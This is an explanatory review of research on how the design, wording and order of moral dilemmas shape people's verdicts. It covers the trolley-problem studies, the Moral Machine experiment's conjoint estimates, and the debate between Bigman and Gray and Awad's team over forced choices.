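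McHugh and colleagues noticed that the man in the waving story dies as a side effect, while the man in the beckoning story dies as a means, so the two stories alone can't separate the effect of the gesture from the effect of the death's role. They wrote the two missing versions, one in which a wave brings a man's body into the trolley's path and one in which beckoning kills someone as a side effect, and gave all four to 305 students at the University of Limerick. The gesture made no detectable difference (p = 0.95), and an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, supported this result. Whether the death was a means or a side effect changed the share who would act by 55 to 58 percentage points.

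Trust also varied with the role of the death. This removes the evidence that the gesture mattered, but it is consistent with Railton's broader theory, because people may well distrust someone who uses another person's death as a means.

The main study by McHugh and colleagues varied both whether the action used force and whether the death was a means or a side effect. Its 2,213 participants each judged versions of four plots, about a trolley, a car, a bus and an escalator. In the fitted model, when the death was a side effect, 79% would act without force and 67% with it. When the death was a means, 55% would act without force and 47% with it. Force therefore lowered the share by 12 points when the death was a side effect and by 8 when it was a means. Greene and colleagues had found that force mattered only when the death was a means.

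Differences between the stories may explain part of this disagreement. In the later study, every bus story involves force, no car story does, and no trolley story combines force with a death that is a side effect. In one bus story, 56% would push a large man onto a suicide bomber, although the death is a means. Plot differences like these affect the estimate for force. McHugh and colleagues advise caution about the interaction because two standard measures of model fit gave conflicting results on whether to include it. The evidence that force and the role of the death each matter is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about how they combine.

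### When the utilitarian answer is always to act

In all the trolley stories above, the option that saves more lives is also the one that requires action. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confound in their own design, and Crone and Laham (2017) examine it in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences*. In a standard dilemma, a person who merely prefers acting to doing nothing will therefore look like a utilitarian.

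Someone who chooses to act in 70% of dilemmas, whatever the numbers, scores as 70% utilitarian on an ordinary battery, where acting saves more people. In a reversed version, a stranger has already turned the trolley away from five workers and toward one, and the participant can turn it back. The utilitarian choice is now to leave the lever alone, so the same person scores 30%. A battery with equal numbers of both kinds gives 50%, which is the right score for someone who pays no attention to how many people die.

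In the standard sacrificial dilemmas, acting and maximising are perfectly correlated, so people's answers can't show which of the two they favour. This confound is more severe than the partial overlap between "personal" and "means" in the battery of Moore, Clark and Kane. Crone and Laham separated action from moral code in a pair of studies and found that a general tendency to endorse action predicted answers to sacrificial dilemmas about as well as people's preferred moral code did. Some researchers now write both dilemmas in which acting maximises and dilemmas in which not acting does. The CNI model of Gawronski and colleagues, for instance, separately estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and general preference for inaction.

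When the option that saves more lives is also the one that requires action, a general preference for acting can look like utilitarian judgment. This is a serious problem for claims about how utilitarian a person or group is, including claims about patients with brain damage, who might be readier to act for reasons unrelated to the number of lives saved. It is less of a problem for the difference in approval between the footbridge and switch dilemmas, because both require action, so that preference should raise approval of both.

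### Impure or strange?

The same problem affects stories unrelated to trolleys. Some psychologists hold that people have separate moral responses to harm and to impurity, and have tested this by comparing verdicts on two sets of stories. The harm stories tend to be about abuse or murder, and the impurity stories about acts such as eating a dead pet dog or having sex with a chicken carcass. People judge the two sets differently, which many researchers took as evidence that different mental processes produce the verdicts.

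Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015) that the selection of stories could explain the difference. The standard impurity stories are stranger and less severe than the harm stories, so the label "purity" also marks strangeness and low severity, much as "personal" marked severity and length in the dilemmas for the scanner. Gray and Keeney called this scenario sampling bias, since researchers had in effect drawn their harms from grave, familiar crimes and their impurities from minor, bizarre ones. To separate these features, a set of vignettes would need the combinations that writers tend to leave out, such as a familiar and serious impurity, or a bizarre but trivial harm like pinching strangers with salad tongs.

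Their argument does not show that harm and impurity work alike, and it is debatable how far strangeness should be controlled. People may find an act strange partly because they find it impure. If so, a set of vignettes that holds strangeness constant removes some of the difference it is meant to measure.

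## What did the design of the Moral Machine build into its data?

A computer can assemble dilemmas from parts and vary each part at random, which prevents most of the accidental pairings found in hand-written sets. The Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016, used this method to ask visitors what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since trained preference models on these choices, and *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) includes code for putting the same kind of dilemma to language models. But the site's designers still chose which groups could face each other, how often each kind of dilemma would appear and what answers a visitor could give, and all three choices affected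 the results.

### Thirteen accidents

In every dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car have suddenly failed. One picture shows who dies if the car stays on course, the other shows who dies if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

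The site has 20 characters: a man and a woman, a boy and a girl, male and female versions of an elderly person, a large person, an athlete, an executive and a doctor, and also a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. They appear as small icons, which visitors may misread. A "see description" button opens a text that lists the characters and their fates. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among people who had read the text, and concluded that their main results may understate people's preferences. But visitors chose whether to read it, so those who did may have been more careful.

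A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, with any mix of up to five characters on each side. The other twelve cover six dimensions, two dilemmas for each, and the site builds the opposing groups by a fixed rule:

| Dimension | How the site builds the two groups |
|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts |
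| Age | Children, adults and elderly people, with each character facing an older one of the same sex |
| Fitness | Large people, ordinary adults and athletes, with each character facing a fitter one of the same sex |
| Social value | Equal numbers, with each character facing one from a higher rank: homeless person or criminal; man or woman; executive, doctor or pregnant woman |
| Number | Two identical groups, with one to four extra characters added to one side |

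The ranks in the social-value row reflect how the researchers expected people to see these characters, and the published estimate uses only the homeless person and the executives.

The site also varies three other attributes at random in each of these dilemmas: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether both groups are pedestrians or one is inside the car, and whether there are crossing signals and who is obeying them. Together the rules allow about 26 million different dilemmas. The site randomizes the order of the 13 dilemmas and the left-right position of the two pictures. The estimates were very similar at every position in the sequence, so order effects are not a serious worry.

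### Combinations that never occur

The design avoids some of the problems of the older batteries. In a gender dilemma, for example, a female doctor faces a male doctor and a girl faces a boy, so sex is not confounded with age or profession. Other labels in the table are more confounded.

The age result averages over comparisons of children with adults, adults with elderly people, and children with elderly people, so an adult is the older character in some pairs and the younger one in others. Awad and colleagues describe the result as a preference for sparing the young over the elderly, but only two of the six possible one-against-one pairs put a child against an elderly person.

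In the number dilemmas, the larger group always contains the same characters as the smaller one, plus extras. Youth and numbers therefore never conflict, so these dilemmas can't show whether a visitor would save three elderly people rather than one child. Only the one random dilemma in each session can present such a conflict. The extras can also be any of the 20 characters, so a dilemma about saving "more lives" may be a choice between a man and a man with a cat.

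Passengers do not cross the road, so they cannot cross legally or illegally. Some pedestrians were jaywalking, so comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would have mixed the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of breaking the law. To avoid this, the researchers estimated the preference for pedestrians over passengers only from dilemmas without signals, and the preference for law-abiding people only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, one with a green light and the other with a red one.

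The designers also ruled out some pairings. Passengers never face other passengers, since that would take a second car, and staying on course is always paired with swerving. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained a neural network on the data in *ConjointNet*, point out that the experiment "did not follow a fully randomized design", which the standard analysis requires. Awad and colleagues had already argued that their restrictions on pairing do not bias the estimates but limit them to dilemmas that follow the same restrictions. That seems right, but the limits are easy to forget when each preference is reported as a single number.

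### What the estimates average over

To turn the choices into nine preferences, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes at once. For each attribute they calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as how much a change in one attribute alters the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over the other attributes in the proportions that the study used.

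Those proportions matter if attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose that people favour the younger group by 60 points when there are no crossing signals, but by only 20 points when there are, because then they also care about who is breaking the law. The AMCE for age depends on how often the study shows each kind of dilemma:

| Share of dilemmas without signals | Calculation | AMCE for age |
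|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 | 56 points |
| 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 | 40 points |
| 10% | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 | 24 points |

People's views are the same in all three rows. If signals made no difference to the effect of age, the mix would not matter.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2019) explain in *External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the AMCE of a political candidate's sex is a weighted average of its effects among candidates who are pro-choice Democrats, pro-life Democrats, pro-choice Republicans and pro-life Republicans, and that whoever designs the study chooses the weights. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), the same researchers reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals and found that 88% showed every level of every attribute equally often, which produces many candidates who are rare in real life. One such study had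 found that being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues averaged over the characteristics of actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

The Moral Machine showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them. Awad and colleagues called the site's proportions "not defensible" and reweighted the data to give each legal condition equal influence, because the imbalance would distort the averages. But an even split is not obviously closer to real traffic, and they say that the frequency of such dilemmas on the road is extremely hard to estimate. When there is no natural mix to aim for, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend checking how the AMCE changes under several different mixes. That check could be done here, because Awad and colleagues also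 estimated the effects of the characters' attributes separately for each legal condition.

The largest AMCEs were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and younger characters over older ones. Preferences for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, fit people, women and pedestrians followed in that order, with a slight preference for staying on course last. The AMCE was 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course. With 35.2 million decisions, the standard error for age was only 0.0008, but it reflects chance variation in the answers, not the designers' choices.

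In an age dilemma the younger group always faces an older one, so if people spare the younger group with probability p, they spare the older one with probability 1 − p. The AMCE is the difference, 2p − 1. An AMCE of 0.49 therefore means that people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time, and 0.06 means that they let the car stay on course about 53% of the time.

The same people would have produced a smaller AMCE for age under a different design. Suppose that half of the age dilemmas had set two groups of the same age against each other. Visitors have to spare one group, so each would survive half the time on average in these dilemmas. Overall, the survival rate of younger groups would fall from 74.5% to about 62%, that of older groups would rise from 25.5% to about 38%, and the AMCE would be half as large. The site later added a few dilemmas of this kind, which Awad and colleagues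 left out of their main results. They expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve five of the nine effects and increase the effects of staying on course, being a pedestrian and obeying the law, because fewer other differences can affect the choice when the groups are alike. The ranking of the nine preferences therefore depends partly on how often the designers made the groups differ in each attribute.

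In the site's own results, for example, the AMCE from the species dilemmas, where pets always face humans, was even larger than the one for age. Among characters who were alone on their side in the fully random dilemmas, a cat's chance of survival was only 0.16 below that of an adult man or woman. A lone character in a random dilemma may face as many as five others and will often lose regardless of who it is, which leaves less room for its species to matter.

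An AMCE can even have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Discussion: Conjoint Controversy*, summarises this criticism by Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, who argue that the measure combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Suppose that 40% of visitors spare the women in every gender dilemma, and the other 60% spare the men in 60% of them. The women then survive in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of dilemmas and the AMCE is +0.28, although most visitors prefer to spare men. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, likewise distinguishes estimating how an attribute affects the chance of selection from uncovering what people prefer, which calls for a different measure.

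### Choosing with no way to decline

The Moral Machine forces visitors to choose between outcomes, so they cannot answer that the car should ignore age or sex. The missing answer matters for policy. The German Ethics Commission's 2017 rules prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues warned that governments which give children no special status should expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child.

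Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can decline to favor either group. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, with one question for each of eight attributes, leaving out species. A random half of the participants had two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. With two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but with the third option available, 97.9% chose to treat them equally.

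Because people were assigned at random, the two halves should have held similar views. At least 85 in every 100 must therefore have been willing to save women if they had to pick, but would have chosen equal treatment if they could. They used sex as a tie-breaker, which looks the same as a strong conviction in forced-choice data.

Bigman and Gray present their two-option results as a close match for the Moral Machine, but the two agree more in direction than in size. Their respondents chose to save women 87.7% of the time, which corresponds to an AMCE of about 0.75. On the Moral Machine, the effect of sex was smaller than the effect of age, which was 0.49. One likely reason for the difference is that the survey question mentioned only sex, whereas visitors to the website could also consider the signals, the passengers and the car's course.

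They draw a comparison with race, which the Moral Machine did not include. If the site had made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. In a further study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, sex and status. This was also a forced choice, but between two policies rather than two victims, which is closer to what a regulator has to decide.

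### The reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues made three arguments. The first was that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers, for example by deciding every dilemma on some other attribute. If millions had done so, they wrote, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

This would be true only if nearly everyone had done so. Suppose that 51% of visitors paid no attention to age and the other 49% always spared the younger group. The AMCE would be 0.49, although more than a million of the site's 2.3 million users had ignored age completely. It would also be 0.49 if every visitor spared the younger group 74.5% of the time. Researchers could use the public data to distinguish these cases, because each session includes two age dilemmas. In the first case, about 62% of visitors would spare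 the younger group both times, and in the second about 56% would.

The arithmetic also supports Bigman and Gray. At most 51% of visitors can have ignored age entirely, but 77.3% of the people in their survey chose to treat young and old equally. If the two groups were at all similar, many visitors who would have preferred equal treatment must have favoured the young when they had to choose.

The second argument is about the survey's wording, which uses "kill" in the first two options but not in the third. Awad and colleagues point out that the third could just as accurately have told the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less attractive wording in another study, saying that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equal treatment was 16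 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the samples also differed. The first study used samples designed to resemble the American and British populations, and the second used 843 Americans from an online panel. Even so, 92.6% of the second group wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% wanted it to ignore fitness, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The clearest change was that 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law.

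### Where the sliders started

The third argument came from unpublished Moral Machine data. After a session, visitors could set nine sliders, one for each attribute, to show how much that attribute should count. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. The sliders did not mention killing. Awad and colleagues analysed 585,531 users who had moved at least one slider. On species, number, age and the law, most people's answers leaned the same way as their choices in the dilemmas. On sex, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, for which the AMCEs were small, the most common answer was the midpoint. They found a clear conflict only on social status, where visitors had favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

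For sex and fitness, the sliders agree with Bigman and Gray that equality is the most popular answer. The real disagreement is about age.

However, the site started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on that user's answers in the dilemmas. A slider that a user left alone therefore repeats the forced choices and adds no independent evidence. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but the number who moved each slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. For the least-used slider, about two thirds of the final positions were the site's estimates.

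Awad and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the analysis with only the people who had moved the slider in question, and they found the same pattern. That removes the untouched sliders but not anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value. Someone who begins far toward the baby's end and feels that this is too much may move the slider partway back and stop before the middle. The starting points were also noisy. If the site used only the two dilemmas on each dimension, visitors who ignored age would have spared the same age group both times in half of their sessions, and the age slider would then have started at one end.

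Anchoring would pull the slider answers toward the forced choices and make the two methods appear to agree. The agreement on age is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, even with 585,531 users. The conflict over status is stronger evidence, because people moved their sliders to the midpoint even though they started in favour of the executives. The published distributions don't show how large the anchoring was, but starting the sliders at the midpoint for a random half of users would have measured it.

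### What would equal treatment require?

Bigman and Gray's third option has another problem. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equally" does not determine what a car should do. If a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man, it has to hit one of them. They suggest that most people who choose equal treatment want impartiality, in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense that certain considerations have no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out sex as a reason, but the car still needs a rule for choosing.

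The car could be impartial by always staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between staying and swerving. These rules do not all treat people equally in every sense. If the car always stays on course, the woman dies because she happened to be in its way, so she and the man do not have the same chance of surviving. If three people are on one side and one is on the other, a random choice gives everyone the same chance but is as likely to kill three as one.

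To see whether the rule matters, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people dilemmas about age, sex and status. The third option was always one of these rules, and it stated that someone would die. Participants chose it 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. The attribute mattered even more:

| Third option | Men and women | Young and old |
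|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average of the three) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last one is small. Paulo and colleagues also told participants to pay careful attention to differences between the options, which may have encouraged them to give different answers to similar questions. But the gap between the columns is too wide for these problems to explain easily. Under all three wordings, about nine people in ten or more want the car to ignore sex, while support for ignoring age falls from a large majority to a minority as the option becomes more explicit about what the car will do.

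The Moral Machine could not record any of these rules as a preference for impartiality. A visitor who always kept the car on course would appear to strongly prefer inaction, and one who flipped a coin would appear not to be paying attention.

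## How much do wording and order change people's verdicts?

Bigman and Gray disagreed with Awad's team partly over whether an option that contains the word "kill" can be compared with one that doesn't. Psychologists have measured the effects of wording and order by giving randomly chosen groups of people the same case in different words, or the same cases in a different order. Most wording changes shift the average verdict only a little, but a few reverse it. Order has a large effect on some cases and almost none on others, and the switch case is among those it affects most.

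### Killing one or saving five

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read a "Kill" wording and half read a "Save" wording of the same outcomes. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people were more likely to agree with turning the trolley if the sentence mentioned saving the five than if it mentioned killing the one, although everyone knew that both would happen.

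*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this type, with almost 50,000 participants. When different people read the two wordings, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If half of people approved of an act under one wording, a shift of 0.22 would mean that about 59% approved under the other.

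Some frames have a much larger effect. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) used a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 800 people if nothing is done. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so that 600 people will die under Program A. Among philosophers, 79% chose Program B when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. Among people with graduate degrees in other subjects, the figures were 83% and 43%, so the change of wording reversed the majority in both groups.

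The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two versions describe different facts, and choosing differently is reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect a second problem as much as the first. Each participant then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and the wording had less effect there. The result is still hard to apply to trolley cases, because the choice between a certain outcome and a gamble also depends on people's attitude to risk.

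*Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* reports an experiment on 591 students in 12 groups, which differed in the dilemma, the frame (positive, neutral or negative) and the number of workers saved (5 or 15). The frame affected the students' answers, but its effect varied with the dilemma and the number of workers saved. Researchers therefore can't measure a frame's effect once and subtract it from every verdict in a battery.

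It is also hard to say which wording is neutral. The usual question calls for a yes or no to one act and doesn't describe the alternative. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which Kusev and colleagues spelled out both options: sacrifice one workman to save five, or sacrifice five to save one. People became more willing to sacrifice the one. This wording gives more information, but it also changes how inaction is described, since someone who leaves the lever alone lets five people die but hardly sacrifices them to save the sixth.

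Rai and Holyoak (2010), in *Moral Principles or Consumer Preferences?*, question a method some psychologists use to look for moral principles, which is to write pairs of dilemmas that differ in one small respect and see whether verdicts change. They wrote such pairs themselves, but took the differences from research on shopping and risk, not from moral philosophy. In one experiment, they asked people for reasons to sacrifice one life to save others, and those asked for more reasons were less willing to do it. Consumer researchers have found a similar effect, in which someone who struggles to list many reasons for buying a product may conclude that the case for it is weak. In another experiment, willingness to sacrifice depended on how many people were in danger as well as on how many would be saved.

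Cushman and colleagues propose that anything that reliably changes verdicts counts as a principle. By that definition, the number of reasons an experimenter asks for could be a principle. A matched pair can show that a factor affects verdicts, but the researcher has to argue separately that the factor is a moral one.

### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

Researchers also ask different questions after the story. They ask whether an act is wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and then compare results as if the words were equivalent. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested whether the wording matters with 740 Americans and 15 vignettes about trolleys, incest, lying, drunk driving and other subjects. Each participant saw one of the four adjectives throughout, with or without "morally" in front of it, and rated every act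 from 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable).

Ratings averaged 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The choice of adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the word "morally" for less than 1%. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words, noting that wording changed how strongly people condemned an act but did not move ratings across the midpoint of the scale.

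That is true of the averages for each type of story, but not of every vignette. Two stories were about someone eating unusual food sloppily, once in private and once in public. The public version's average rating was 5.52 without "morally" and 4.44 with it. The midpoint is 5, so adding the word moved the average verdict from slightly unacceptable to slightly acceptable. Averaging the two stories gives 4.09 and 3.37, both on the acceptable side, which hides the reversal. The effect may be sensible, because bad table manners can be wrong without being morally wrong.

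In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) asked each participant several questions about the same dilemma: whether sacrificing someone was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. Participants saw three versions of the dilemma, which said that the act was legal, said that it carried four years in prison, or did not mention the law. Average condemnation on a 7-point scale was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law went unmentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal.

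The law affected answers to every question, but its effect on "impermissible" was nearly twice as large as on the others. This suggests that some people hear a question about permissibility as partly about what the law allows. The evidence for this is limited, because the difference between the questions disappeared when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma, and they kept only the 660 of 1,397 people who had taken in the legal information.

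"Should" and "best action" drew harsher ratings than the other four questions. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal think people were protecting their reputations, because approving of a sacrifice can look cold. A simpler explanation is that someone can believe an act is permissible without believing that the agent ought to do it. This difference affects comparisons between the large trolley surveys, because Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was permissible and Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do.

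Vignettes also commonly differ in whether they are about "you" or a named stranger. Demaree-Cotton's review includes a study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz in which 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to kill one person to save five, and 90% thought it permissible for "John". In a study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, someone could save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Among people who were not philosophers, 19% thought that "you" would be obliged to shoot and 53% thought that "Jim" would be. The effect was reversed among philosophers, at 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that these are framing effects, because readers know a good deal about themselves and nothing about Jim.

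### Which case came first

O'Hara and colleagues also varied order, which affected ratings of the trolley stories far more than the adjectives did. Half the participants read the side-track case first and the footbridge case last, and the other half read them in reverse order. The average rating of the three trolley stories was 3.73 when the side track came first and 4.90 when the footbridge did. Order accounted for about 8% of the variation in these ratings.

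In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) noticed that several earlier studies had found a similar pattern, in which order changed judgments of turning the trolley but had little effect on judgments of the cases it was paired with. In a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people accepted turning the trolley when they judged that case first, but only 78% did after judging the footbridge case. Acceptance of pushing the man off the footbridge was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Petrinovich and O'Neill had asked people how far they agreed with turning the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5. In Wiegmann and colleagues' reanalysis, the average rating was 2.9 when the trolley came first and 1.5 when it followed two stories about killing a healthy person to save five patients. Ratings of the medical stories hardly changed.

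Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that judging a case most people reject lowers approval of an acceptable case that follows it, but that judging an acceptable case first generally does not raise approval of a bad one. They tested this on 50 people with five versions of the trolley problem. Ratings of the switch case averaged 4.08 out of 6 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The push case averaged 2.16 in both orders.

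With 25 people in each group, however, this experiment could easily have missed a small effect on the push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, was much better placed to find one. They asked how bad each act was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Case | Average if first | Average if second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the boxcar with a switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
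| Dropping someone through a trap door | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Pushing someone | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The push looked slightly better after the switch case, but an experiment with 25 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in ten. So the order effects are asymmetric, but only in degree.

Cases between the switch and the footbridge can matter more than either of those two. The loop story, of which Ned's case is a version, involves no pushing but still uses the death as a means. It therefore separates a rule against pushing from a rule against using a death as a means, which agree about the switch and the footbridge. Demaree-Cotton reports that in an experiment by Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 34% of people denied that turning the trolley in the loop case was permissible when they saw the switch case first, but 56% did when they saw the footbridge first. If the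 majority verdict depends on which case people saw first, it is poor evidence for either rule.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka suspects that the order of cases has influenced philosophers' views. In a comment on Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, he quotes an earlier article suggesting that philosophers accept turning the trolley in loop cases partly because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary switch case. When Otsuka showed students the bridge case first and then a new looping case, most of those willing to vote thought it impermissible to kill the one person in either case. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had briefly checked published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

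### Are philosophers any steadier?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size among philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The philosophers may not have thought much about these cases, or may have answered too quickly. In 2015 the researchers therefore asked participants about their familiarity, expertise and prior opinions. They also told half of the participants to consider other versions of each case and made that half wait 15 seconds before answering.

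Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect of order. People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer and drew more distinctions between the cases, but order affected them just as much. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be chance, since there were only 99 of them, but nothing suggests that order affected them less.

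*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, published in Daily Nous, describes a later experiment that tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Ethicists showed some of the biases too, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Expertise may therefore help a little with some irrelevant influences, but it has not been shown to help with the order of trolley cases.

Changes in wording and order can shift verdicts enough to matter, but they usually leave most people's verdicts unchanged. Demaree-Cotton collected 30 statistically significant effects of order, wording and context on moral judgments. The share of people giving a particular verdict changed by 20 percentage points on average, with a range from 4 to 40. She infers that about 80% of people would have given the same verdict under the other presentation. That figure does not settle whether moral judgment is reliable.

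The 80% figure could be too high or too low. If 30 people in 100 would switch from approval to disapproval and 10 would switch the other way, the approval rate changes by only 20 points, although 40 people change their verdict. A 20-point shift therefore means that at least 20% of verdicts depended on the presentation. But the average leaves out comparisons with no significant effect, so it overstates the effect of framing and order across all the cases tested.

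### One battery, three rules

Wiegmann and colleagues' five cases show how order can change the rule a researcher derives. In each case, a runaway train will kill three workers unless Karl, a railway employee, does something that kills one other person. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should do it, and the table counts ratings of 4 or more as a yes. One group judged the cases from the bottom of the table to the top, and another judged them in reverse order. In a pilot study, 100 other people each judged a single case.

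| What Karl does | Yes, judged alone | Yes, side track first | Yes, push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a large person off a bridge to stop the train | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Drops a person through a trap door to stop the train | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| Sends a train with a person inside into its path | 70% | 60% | 28% |
| Sends an empty train into its path, running over a person on the way | 90% | 68% | 28% |
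| Turns the train onto a side track where one person stands | 85% | 68% | 32% |

Suppose a researcher has only one of these columns and looks for the simplest rule that matches every majority verdict. People who judged one case alone rejected only the push, so the rule is that Karl may not shove anyone to their death. People who began with the side track rejected the push and the trap door. In both, a person's body stops the train, while in the other three cases the death is a side effect, so the rule is that Karl may not use someone's death as a means, which is the principle of double effect. People who began with the push rejected every case, so the rule is that Karl may not kill one person to save three.

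Under each presentation, the rule derived from it also predicts individual verdicts better than the other two rules do:

| Rule | Cases judged alone | Side track first | Push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shoving | 77% | 64% | 38% |
| No using a death as a means | 73% | 65% | 50% |
| No killing one to save three | 35% | 46% | 74% |

The researcher would not detect an order effect from held-out accuracy, because the people set aside for testing would have seen the cases in the same order as everyone else.

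Some of these differences are fragile. In the group that began with the side track, 13 of 25 people rejected the trap door, so if one of them had answered differently, the researcher would have found the rule against shoving. When people judged the trap door alone, 60% said yes but the average rating was 3.4, just below the midpoint of 3.5, so a researcher who averaged ratings would have found the rule about means. The difference between these two rules and the complete ban is much better supported, because approval of the side-track case was 36 percentage points lower when it came last, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 62 points.

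Giving each order to half the participants would stop order from systematically favouring one case, but it would not show how people judge a case they see alone. In these data, combining the two orders would give 50% approval for the side-track case, compared with 85% among people who saw only that case.

### What carries a verdict over?

Researchers could predict which vignette sets are prone to order effects if they knew why one case affects another. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested which features of the footbridge story lower approval of the switch case.

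They first tested whether the footbridge story lowers ratings of the switch case simply by upsetting people. Before judging the switch case, some participants read about a brother and sister who have sex, and others read a news report about a couple who neglected their baby to look after a virtual child online. Neither story affected their ratings. The switch case averaged 4.02 out of 6 on its own and 3.28 after the footbridge case, in a sample of about 200.

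Next they tried to produce an effect in the other direction. They asked some students to justify approving the switch case, hoping that the stated reason would carry over to the later cases. Other students first read a story in which Karl can stop only one of two trains, one threatening three people and the other threatening one. Nearly everyone would save the three, so the story should have brought the idea of saving more lives to mind. Neither method raised approval of the later cases, but each group had only about 20 to 35 people.

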